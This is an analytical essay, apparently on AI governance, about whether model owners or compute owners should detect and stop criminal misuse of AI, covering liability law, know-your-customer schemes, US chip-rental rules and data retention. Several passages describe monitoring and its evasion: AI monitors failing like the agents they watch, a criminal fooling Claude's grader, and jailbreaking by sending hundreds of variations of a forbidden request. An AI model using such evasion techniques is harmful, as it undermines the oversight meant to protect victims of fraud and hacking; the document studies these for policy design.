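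In October OpenAI announced bans on clusters of Russian and Iranian accounts. The Russian group had set up a fake think tank in Latin America and hired local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they were working for. It had also tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a news report about one of the events. OpenAI rated the campaign five on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it has given, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

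The Russians had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told reporters that they were looking for a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught" (KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026)). But the reports were not reliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* recounts that the Russians had asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for, and OpenAI could not confirm all their claims.

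The Iranian accounts placed almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines. The first article appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the ban. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had closed, and Anthropic says it chose its September cases for being notable and new rather than typical. Outsiders cannot work out what share of misuse either company catches, because unnoticed operations do not appear in any report. The reports do show that model owners can find organised wrongdoing that victims and police had not traced to its source.

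### Whether the law should require monitoring

So far model owners do most of this by choice. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that American law should not let online platforms such as Facebook and Amazon choose whether to do such work. Courts and Congress have largely protected these platforms from lawsuits over what their users do. Lawmakers in the 1990s feared that liability would stifle a new industry, and expected market pressure to make platforms police themselves.

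Spier and Van Loo think that expectation was wrong. A platform earns money from bad actors as well as good ones. Many victims are strangers to the platform, so it loses no customers when they are harmed. The bad actors are often judgment-proof. The defence that platforms could not check everybody has also weakened. It was reasonable when checking meant paying people to read bulletin boards, but Facebook now disables more than a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically, and Amazon says its system stops bad sellers before they list a product.

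In early cases, American courts gave great weight to whether a platform had already been editing what its users posted. Spier and Van Loo object that this rewards inaction, because a platform that takes no precautions can use that fact as a defence. They would ask instead whether the platform had the technical and financial ability to prevent the harm. Model owners would have the same incentive to do nothing if only those that run classifiers could be held liable for running them carelessly, since running none would then be the safest legal choice.

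The argument carries over to AI fairly well. Spier and Van Loo suggest that the more a platform's algorithms decide what reaches its users, the less it costs to build safety into them. A model owner is an extreme case, because its model writes every answer. But Spier and Van Loo think it could be enough in typical cases to hold a platform liable only when it has failed to take reasonable care. Where misuse is very hard to detect, they would consider requiring the platform to act only after somebody has reported the problem.

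Spier and Van Loo also want courts to avoid setting damages too high, since a platform that faces excessive damages will remove lawful users. In their example, a bad actor does harm of H = 40 to strangers, gives other users a benefit of B = 15 and earns the platform revenue of R = 10. The harm exceeds the total benefit of 25, so the platform ought to remove him, and it will if it has to pay the full 40. But if R is 30, the total benefit is 45 and society gains slightly from letting him stay. A platform that owed 40 would remove him anyway. Spier and Van Loo would therefore set damages at H − B, here 25. The platform then keeps a user only if R is greater than H − B, that is, only if the total benefit R + B is greater than the harm H.

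A court would struggle to apply the formula to a model owner, because a general-purpose model's benefit to everyone who isn't a criminal is enormous and nobody has measured it. The useful lesson is that full liability for every misuse would push owners towards banning anyone who looked doubtful. In the economic model in Hua and Spier's *Holding Platforms Liable* (2025), platform liability is unnecessary if the firms using the platform can pay for all the harm they do. If they can't, making the platform pay the remainder gives it more reason to audit them and block the harmful ones. On that reasoning, a model owner should worry much more about an anonymous start-up than about a large bank.

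A monitoring duty could also be a condition of legal protection. The legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig proposed this in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020) for AI systems in general, including software. He argued that ordinary negligence law fits AI badly because it depends on what a careful company would have foreseen, and AI behaves in ways its designers cannot foresee. He would therefore set some precautions in advance. A company would have to monitor its systems for unexpected behaviour, warn potential victims, build in an emergency shutdown, and keep repairing the system after the sale.

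A company would be liable if it neglected these duties. If it met them, it would escape product liability, and a victim would have to prove negligence. This protection is much weaker than the immunity Ball proposes, since a victim could still win a case over ordinary carelessness. Rachum-Twaig notes that the records a company keeps to qualify might help the victim prove negligence. A company might therefore prefer not to keep them, but without monitoring it would lose the protection. The European Union is also increasing the pressure on companies with a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software.

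Rachum-Twaig would give each duty to whichever party is best placed to perform it, so he does not single out model owners. The monitoring he proposes is also meant to catch machines that behave unexpectedly. The Klub Romantis receptionist did what its operator wanted, so monitoring only for unexpected behaviour would not have caught it. To help prevent fraud, the duty would also have to cover how customers behave.

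### Supervising AI agents

Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring can work for AI agents. He compares a person or firm that gives an agent a task to an employer who has to monitor staff. Watching an agent that works at superhuman speed and scale is expensive. Its performance on some tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge even afterwards, and it may do things that no one thought to watch for. People are also poor supervisors of a system designed to outperform them.

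Other AI systems could monitor the agents, an approach Kolt calls promising but possibly perilous. The monitors may fail in the same ways as the agents, and people who trust the monitors will rely on the agents more, so a failure does more damage. He adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them.

Some of the attacks in Anthropic's September report were certainly too fast for human review, because an investigator who opened the file the next morning would have found the crime already finished. A criminal group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another breach, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

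The model owner has an advantage that Kolt's employer lacks. An agent has to call the model again for nearly every step it takes, so an owner that detects misuse can stop the agent in the middle of its work by blocking the next call. But most steps in an attack look harmless one at a time, and Anthropic says that it is still developing ways to detect misuse that unfolds over many steps. Kolt's worry about AI monitors also applies. In the study of 832 accounts, Claude itself graded the users' technical skill, so a criminal who describes his work in a way that fools Claude may fool the grader as well.

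### Privacy

The evidence against the scammers and the Russian operatives came from conversations they thought were private. An owner that can read those conversations can also read everyone else's. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and divorces, and companies paste in contracts and source code. Once an owner keeps such records, others will want them too, and Anthropic has published reports on government requests for user data.

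Supporters reply that software does most of the reading and that staff see only what it flags. This does protect users, but in the example above, investigators who opened every flagged account would look through the conversations of about 5,000 innocent people to find 95 criminals. Rachum-Twaig would require privacy by design, so that the monitor could follow the machine's behaviour without seeing personal data, for example by stripping out names or watching network traffic instead of readable text. This would work for some signals, such as a hundred accounts that share a payment card. It would work less well for a romance scam, where the evidence is in the text of the messages.

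An owner could narrow the search by reserving human review for serious harms, hiding names until an investigator has a reason to see them, and deleting old records quickly. Each step would make it miss some cases, and it has very little to investigate when customers negotiate for it to keep no records at all.

### Power in a few hands

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and each writes its own usage policy and can change it. Business Today reported that Anthropic had tightened Claude's rules on elections, weapons and surveillance, among other things. No legislature voted for these stricter rules, though many people would welcome them. A campaign group that was found to have broken them would have to argue its case with the company. Governments are customers too, and Anthropic has been in dispute with the Pentagon over its terms. As businesses depend more on a few models, usage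 policies become more like laws that private companies write and enforce.

An owner can also do harm by banning a customer wrongly, since a firm that has built its product on one model could lose its business in an afternoon. Spier and Van Loo count the losses of people whom platforms block by mistake as a social cost, and Rachum-Twaig points out that carelessly shutting down a system from a distance may itself be negligent. An owner should give an established customer notice, reasons and a quick review by a person, except where waiting would allow serious harm.

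One reply is that customers who dislike an owner's rules can choose another model, but anything that makes it easier for a newspaper to switch also makes it easier for a scammer. A better answer is to separate making the rules from enforcing them. Banks have to report suspicious payments, but they don't decide what counts as money laundering. Legislators could likewise list the uses that every model owner must try to detect, and let an independent body hear complaints. Owners would still have to judge many doubtful cases, but they would apply public rules to the most serious ones.

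### What the owner cannot see or recall

A model owner sees the text of a request but not its context. A security tester and a criminal may both ask for a program that finds weak passwords. Anthropic tries to tell them apart with its Cyber Verification Program. It in effect asks customers for the missing context, and lets people who defend computer systems continue work that it would otherwise restrict. This is practical for a few dangerous specialities, but not for every use of a model.

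The model owner sometimes does not know who is using its model. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's report stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company, a legitimate customer, was better placed than the model owner to know that its staff had no reason to probe a French retail chain. For harms like this, the model owner and the operator need each other's information.

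The owner also sees only its own service. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, and OpenAI concluded from them that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. The wider programme apparently employed hundreds of people and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

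This view is hardest to apply when a model's weights are published. Once someone has downloaded the model, its owner receives no requests, has no account to close and cannot repair the copy, and a scammer will ignore the licence. Rachum-Twaig's proposed duty to recall and repair a faulty system works only if the company can still reach it.

The owner controls the decision to publish a model, so it would have to supervise before release. It could test what the model would do for a criminal, train it to refuse, and withhold the weights if the results were bad enough. Users can undo some of that training, so withholding the weights is the only dependable safeguard. If the best models stay on their owners' servers, supervising access to them is still worthwhile, because it denies them to the people who would do the most damage with them. It does much less to stop a romance scammer, since a mediocre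 model can write love letters. But a scammer who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and he has to rent them unless he buys his own.

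## The view that the compute owner should supervise

A scammer who runs a downloaded model on rented chips is out of the model owner's reach, but the company that rents him the chips knows how many he uses, takes his payments and can close his account. Many of the companies that train and run the best models also rent at least some of their machines, so the owners of those machines have the same kind of information and control on a far larger scale. Supporters of this view think governments should make use of these compute owners.

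Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make a detailed case for supervision by compute owners in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They point out that regulators often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that these companies have growing reasons to hide information. Chips are harder to hide because an inspector can find and count them. Their owner can also withhold them, and only a few companies own enough to train a leading model. Since one compute owner serves several AI developers, a regulator could keep track of many developers through a few compute owners.

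Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let some people board, and banks have similar duties to help stop money laundering. Heim and colleagues want oversight by compute owners to supplement the rules for AI developers. This proposal is more modest and easier to defend than giving compute owners the main duty of oversight.

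### Four roles for the compute owner

Heim and colleagues think a compute owner can act as a securer, a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer.

As a securer, the compute owner protects its customers' systems from theft and sabotage. Cloud companies already do much of this work under the shared responsibility model, for example by making it hard for a thief to copy a customer's model weights. This matters for oversight because a model owner can't supervise a stolen copy. Heim and colleagues think the usual measures are probably enough against opportunistic attackers, if customers also protect their own software, but not against well-funded experts.

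As a record keeper, the compute owner stores information about who rented its machines and how much they used. If an AI trading system lost other people's money and the company behind it had kept no records, investigators could use the compute owner's records to find out who ran it. Compute owners already collect most of this information for billing, so this is the easiest role for them to adopt.

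As a verifier, the compute owner checks what customers claim. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before they train a very large model. A customer with thousands of chips says it is training several small models, which it would not have to report. The compute owner compares this claim with how the customer used the chips, and alerts the regulator if the customer seems to have trained one large model. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. They believe a compute owner can probably make these checks without reading a customer's data. It can't confirm which data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

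As an enforcer, the compute owner limits or cuts off a customer's access. It could refuse to supply chips for a large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government. It could also shut down a system that had started copying itself from machine to machine. Milder penalties include slowing the work, taking away some of the chips or charging a fine. Compute owners can close accounts easily, but they can't currently block one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

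Heim and colleagues distinguish verifying that customers follow the rules from enforcing them. A compute owner that finds a violation may only need to report it, and an order to cut off a customer may come from police who have information the compute owner lacks. But they also suggest that compute owners could write safety rules into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. The compute owner would then both write the rules and judge who had broken them, which raises the same worries about private power as a model owner's usage policy.

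### Know-your-customer checks

Under know-your-customer rules, banks must verify who a customer is and who controls it, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States impose similar rules on companies that provide very large amounts of computing power.

The scheme sets a threshold so that the checks apply only to customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. Egan and Heim measure compute by the total number of calculations, and suggest starting at about the level of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The compute owner can work out the total from its bills, because it charges for each chip by the hour. For example, a chip that does 10^15 calculations a second can do 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. A customer using such chips would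 reach a threshold of 2 × 10^25 after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations.

The compute owner has to identify a customer before the customer reaches the threshold. It might collect the company's registration, tax number and list of directors, and the name, birth date and nationality of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would check these against government registries. The customer would also say in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the compute owner might look into anyone the customer sublets the compute to.

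The compute owner then watches for changes. For instance, a customer that said it would only run a finished model might start using its chips in a way that looks like training. The compute owner must also report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's best models need.

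Finally, the compute owner refuses customers whom the rules exclude. Egan and Heim would start with companies on the Entity List, an American list of organisations that face export restrictions. If Congress made safety standards compulsory, the compute owner could also ask for confirmation that a customer followed them. Renting out chips has an advantage over selling them abroad, because the owner can cut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip that has left the country.

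Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their money into smaller amounts. A developer could likewise divide a training run among several cloud companies. The companies would have to share information to detect this, and American antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. The banks were also slow to cooperate. The reporting law was largely unenforced from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A compute owner earns money from every chip-hour it sells, so it would probably also need the threat of penalties to cooperate.

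### Customers who run models

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for companies that train models and left the question of running them for later. Heim and colleagues include customers who run leading models on a large scale, but exclude services that offer a ready-made model. Either plan is hard to apply to ordinary AI systems in use, because the amount of compute a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it does.

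Suppose the scammer rents eight chips for his chatbot. Under the threshold above, he could run them day and night for 79 years before anyone had to check who he was. A company that used 10,000 chips to answer questions about hospital appointments would reach the threshold in 23 days. Egan and Heim accept that some dangerous models need little compute, but they argue that a threshold low enough to catch them all would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

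The compute owner also has no natural time to check a system already in use. A training run has a beginning, a stated purpose and an end, and nobody outside the company can use the model until the run is finished. An operator can make a deployed system harmful in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, and the number of chips it uses may not change.

In a leased cluster, the compute owner is also too far removed from the system's users to supervise them. SpaceX can verify who Anthropic is, but it can't see which of Anthropic's customers is a fraudster. Disconnecting the building to stop him would cut off all the others, whereas Anthropic can close his account. The best the owner of a leased cluster can do is probably to keep the site secure and insist that its tenant monitor its own customers.

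The compute owner is in a much better position when a customer rents a few servers and installs published weights. No model owner is watching, and the account belongs to the operator, so closing it stops only the scammer. But this customer usually uses far less compute than any threshold meant for training runs, so a lighter duty would suit him better. The compute owner could verify the identity of people who rent AI chips, keep records, and investigate when a victim, a bank or the police report a scam, much as Spier and Van Loo suggest for some platforms. This would miss unreported scams, and some criminals would use stolen identities, but the compute owner wouldn't have to read its customers' data.

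### American rules on rented chips

The United States has moved towards making compute owners check their customers, mainly out of concern about foreign rivals and hackers. Donald Trump's first administration ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, added a duty for the companies to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

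According to Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, cloud companies would have had to report each such training run, along with the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule applied only to large models that could help with malicious activity online, such as cyberattacks, but included no way to judge which models could. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, and Lu still described the rule as a draft in autumn 2025. It is unclear whether the department means to finish it. The identity checks have a better chance than the reports on training because they go back to an order from Trump's first term.

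The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but for a long time it did not restrict renting computing power in the same way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could therefore rent them in nearby countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

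A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or has a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

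The rule applies worldwide and adds together data centres that work as one. It also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to these companies. Data centres that served such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule could still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

In practice, data centres abroad now have to know their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip sellers to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether its customers have Chinese owners. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has indicated that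 it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The rule is broader than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. It counts the computing power a customer can use at one time instead of the total calculations, so it covers customers who run models as well as those who train them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also covers any Chinese company above the threshold, while Egan and Heim wanted to restrict only companies on the Entity List until the government understood the risks better. But the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents, and takes little account of the customer's behavior, so it could cover a Chinese weather forecaster but would not cover an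 American fraudster.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers, but does not mention renting chips over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the bureau control foreign users' access to American chips over a network and decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

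The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. Freshfields thought in July that it had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

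Companies that challenge the November rule in court will probably point to this bill. Senator McCormick's office (2025) stated that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" under current law, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had asked Congress to pass the bill. But National Law Review reports that the bureau now considers renting these chips to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on its earlier guidance would have good reason to object.

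### Encrypted data and the constitution

All these measures involve asking a compute owner who its customers are and how much compute they use. A government might also want to know what those customers use the compute for. Lu, a Stanford law graduate, argues that the US Constitution limits how far the government can make compute owners find out.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep data unreadable to the machine's owner even while the chips process it. If the law required a cloud company to report what a customer's model was for, the company might have to break its own protections to find out.

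The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it restricts only the government. A company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons can therefore pass what it finds to the police. If the government forces the company to search, the company may count as the government's agent, and the amendment then applies. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, in which several appeals courts have ruled that companies such as Google and Facebook did not become government agents by scanning their users' files, because the law required them only to report what they found. On her reading, the 2024 proposal would not have made cloud companies government agents either, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but did not make them search. A law that made them inspect customers' models could do so.

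A customer would also need a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is instead more like writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu replies, citing other scholars, that nobody can learn or guess a good encryption key as they could a language. She also notes that the Supreme Court has recently given more protection to data on and from mobile phones. Courts disagree, however, about whether people give up their privacy when they accept a company's terms of service.

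The compute owner could make a separate argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to collect. A customer's name and number of chips would qualify. An opinion on whether the customer's model could help criminals might not, because the compute owner would be partly guessing. Lu also thinks the government could not require a company to write software that unlocks its customers' encrypted data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and this code would express the opposite of what the company had promised.

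The Fourth Amendment argument seems stronger than the First Amendment one. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and a tool for unlocking data could easily count as the latter. The best-known test came in 2016, when Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got in another way, so the court never fully resolved the question. Both arguments apply only when the government compels the search. A compute owner that inspected customers' work under its own contract, for its own business reasons, would probably not violate either amendment, though it might lose customers.

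A scheme limited to metadata, such as accounts, payments and chip-hours, would avoid most of these problems. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute use the same way. Most of what Egan and Heim want compute owners to collect is metadata.

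The drawback is that the government would learn less. Lu accepts that the easiest things to measure may not be the best indicators of danger. For a large training run, metadata is probably enough, because the regulator can use it to identify which developer to question. It would not reveal a romance scam, because eight chips generating romantic messages produce much the same metadata as eight chips generating product descriptions. New technology may eventually help, if a customer's hardware can prove that it is following a rule without revealing anything else.

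### Moving abroad

Customers who dislike one country's rules can rent chips in another. The growth of data centres in South-East Asia suggests that they would, since Chinese companies found other ways to use American chips soon after they could no longer buy them. Heim and colleagues say their plan depends on other countries adopting it too. Egan and Heim add that completely banning Chinese use of American cloud services could push China to build up its own industry.

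The main reply is that the United States can attach conditions to American chips wherever they are, as it did in November. Such conditions work better for large customers than for small ones. Few places can supply a company that needs 100,000 advanced chips, and a data centre that size is hard to hide. The scammer can find eight chips almost anywhere, or buy them. Moving abroad is therefore less of a problem for a scheme that covers only training than for one that tries to catch every harmful use.

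### Small hosts

Know-your-customer checks are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect their scheme to cost much less because it would cover only a few customers of the biggest cloud companies, and they think those companies can afford it.

That is plausible with a threshold set at the level of GPT-4, but the burden grows as the threshold falls. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 750 chips pays about $13 million a year, which easily covers a thorough check. A student who rents one chip for five hours pays $10, so a $20 identity check would cost more than the sale. Small hosts may have many customers like this and would suffer most from a rule that covered everyone. One solution is to require checks only after a customer has spent a few hundred dollars.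 A criminal could then spread his use over a series of small accounts, as bank customers did with their deposits, but he would have to keep moving his chatbot from one to the next.

### Judging a competitor

Compute owners often compete with their customers, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. An owner that has to verify a rival's work could learn when the rival is training a new model and roughly how large it is, though it could probably work out much of this from billing records anyway. The power to refuse work is more worrying, because an owner could gain a lot by delaying a rival's training run by a month for "further checks".

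Heim and colleagues acknowledge that regulators are already looking into competition in this industry, but expect their measures to have a limited effect on it because only very large customers would face them. These are the customers most likely to compete with the compute owner, however. Separating verification from enforcement would help more. A compute owner could report its findings to a regulator, which would decide whether to cut off the customer, except in emergencies such as a spreading worm. The compute owner would lose the freedom to enforce its own safety rules against rivals, and the regulator would need enough experts to decide quickly.

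Compute owners also train and run their own models on their machines. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to this work, so that a company can't escape them by saying it has no customer. But the company would then be reporting on itself, which brings back the problem their plan was supposed to solve, so an outside inspector would have to check the chips that Google or SpaceX keep for themselves.

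## What owners can see and stop

Each of the three views assumes that its proposed supervisor can see enough to supervise. How much model owners and compute owners can see depends on the arrangement and, increasingly, on the privacy terms their customers demand.

Owners can hold account records, machine records and customer content. Account records identify the customer and its payments. Machine records show how many chips the customer uses and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much data goes in and out. Content means the prompts, the answers and any files the customer stores. It is the best evidence of what a customer is doing, but also what customers most want to keep private.

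### Sight and control in the five arrangements

The owner of a leased cluster knows its tenant but not its tenant's customers. SpaceX can probably tell from the power meters and the network how busy Colossus 1 is, but requests normally arrive encrypted, and the tenant's software decrypts them. Disconnecting the site takes minutes but would cut off everyone it serves. A smaller cut would not help much. Withdrawing a tenth of the chips might make every customer wait slightly longer, but it would not slow a fraudster more than anyone else.

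A cloud provider that rents out individual servers sees the account, the payment card, the number of machines, the hours and the network addresses those machines contact, so it can catch some harms much more easily than others. A server that tries passwords on thousands of strangers' computers stands out, and the victims can complain to the provider, but a server that writes love letters for a scam looks ordinary. The provider can suspend an account within minutes, but the account may contain much more than the offending system. If one employee of a supermarket chain misuses a rented server, suspending the chain's account could also take down its website and stock control. Disabling only that server does far less damage, but the provider has to know which one it is. If the customer installed published weights, the model owner sees none of this.

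With managed access, someone upstream of the operator can always see the content at some point, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer. When the operator buys directly from the model owner, the model owner can see it. The model owner can refuse a single request almost instantly and close an account in minutes, but it may not be able to tell the operator's users apart. Suppose 200,000 people use the bank's assistant and one of them keeps trying to extract other customers' details. Unless the bank attaches a code for each user, all the requests reach the model owner under the bank's name. Closing the account would cut off the other 199,999 people, so the model owner should refuse the bad requests and tell the bank.

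When the operator buys access through a cloud provider, the owner or the provider may see the content, depending on their deal. When the operator runs published weights on its own machines, the owner sees nothing, and stopping misuse through the courts could take months.

| Arrangement | What the compute owner sees | What the model owner sees | Fastest stop from outside the operator | Who else loses service |
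|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased cluster | The tenant's identity, payments, power use and traffic volume | Everything, if it is the tenant | The tenant closes one account, in minutes | That account's other users; everyone, if the compute owner disconnects the site |
| Rented cloud servers | Account, payments, chip-hours and network addresses | Nothing, if the weights are published | The cloud provider disables a server or an account, in minutes | Anyone who relies on the same account |
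| Managed access through a cloud | Account, payments and often content | Anything from usage totals to full content | Whoever runs the filter refuses a request, almost instantly | Nobody, unless the filter is wrong |
| Direct managed access | Only that its tenant is busy | Account, payments and content | The model owner refuses a request, almost instantly | Nobody, unless the filter is wrong |
| Operator's own machines | The operator is the compute owner | Nothing | A court order, perhaps in months | The operator's own users |

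### What the machines' signals reveal

The compute owner's machine records are good evidence of how much computing a customer uses, since the owner already counts chip-hours for billing. The owner can also often tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Training a large model ties thousands of chips into a single job. The chips exchange data constantly, run close to full power for weeks and send little data to the outside world. Running a finished model involves many small jobs, and the load rises and falls with demand over the day.

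Heim and colleagues think compute owners could likely develop techniques to tell training from ordinary use, based on billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Their summary gives no error rate and lists robustness to evasion as a remaining challenge. Evasion does not look very hard. A customer could serve users by day and train at night on the same chips, or run pointless work to smooth out the pattern of use. Even honest customers can be hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model learns by producing a huge number of answers and getting scores for them, so much of the training looks like ordinary use. Until regulators have error rates from working data centres, they should treat a classification as a reason to question the customer, not as proof.

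Owners cannot tell from any of these signals what a customer is using the chips for, so the scammer's eight chips look like anyone else's. Knowing who the customer is helps a little, because a bakery renting 5,000 chips would be suspicious.

### How customers limit what owners see

Customers have several ways to keep content from owners, and each hides something different.

Confidential computing hides content from the compute owner because the chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The hardware also signs a report on which software is running there, so the customer can check the software before sending any data. The compute owner still sees the account, the chip-hours and the volume of traffic. The model owner's filter can still check requests if it runs inside the protected area.

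Zero data retention is a promise not to keep prompts and answers after the model has replied. AWS's *Data retention* states that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for access to models, can choose a mode in which their requests are not written to lasting storage or passed to the model owner. Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, because the text passes through the service. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company's filters, usage policy and enforcement systems apply even to customers with zero data retention.

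The owner does lose its record of earlier requests, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why that matters. Some users try to get past a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations of the same forbidden request. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of working, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of 400 will succeed (1 − 0.995^400). An owner that keeps records can see that all 400 came from one account, but one that checks each request and then forgets it has no way to connect them.

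But the owner could notice this pattern without keeping any text. At the start of June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stored neither prompts nor answers but used its classifiers' results to identify recurring behaviour. A running count of refused requests would probably expose the 400 variations. It would not expose a spy who splits an attack into steps that each look like ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that catching the most sophisticated misuse requires storing data long enough to connect it across sessions and accounts. This seems right for espionage and organised hacking, but it is a weaker reason to keep everybody's text to catch cruder abuse.

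Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored data, but they do not hide a prompt while the model is processing it, and they may not cover the owner's safety records. Google Cloud tells customers that it does not use their keys to encrypt the prompt logs it keeps for abuse monitoring.

Anthropic now requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable, its most capable generally available line of models. Companies in regulated industries found this difficult. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that even Microsoft, which resells Claude, restricted its own use of Fable 5 over the rule. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the records in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the records for signs of serious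 misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons. The customer's staff receive and investigate any warnings, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

This design is good against outsiders who steal a customer's access key and against rogue employees, because the customer wants to catch them too. It does little when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warnings go to that customer. Anthropic limits the scheme to organisations it considers eligible, and it can withdraw the temporary exemption from retention after misuse. The scheme therefore depends on judging who the customer is, much like the know-your-customer checks proposed for compute owners.

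### Who reviews the data when a cloud hosts the model

When a cloud provider sells access to another company's model, one of the two has to look for abuse. The providers' documents for autumn 2026 show that the company responsible for this varies from cloud to cloud, even for the same model.

| Service | Anthropic's Claude Fable models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what its classifiers flag. Anthropic receives no content. | Amazon stores flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. OpenAI receives no content. |
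| Google Cloud | Google stores all traffic for up to 30 days. Both companies' automated tools search it, and Google's staff may read what they flag. | The same for the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, with OpenAI's tools in place of Anthropic's. |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic runs the model and reviews flagged content. | Microsoft's automated systems check traffic, and its staff may read flagged samples. OpenAI receives no content. |

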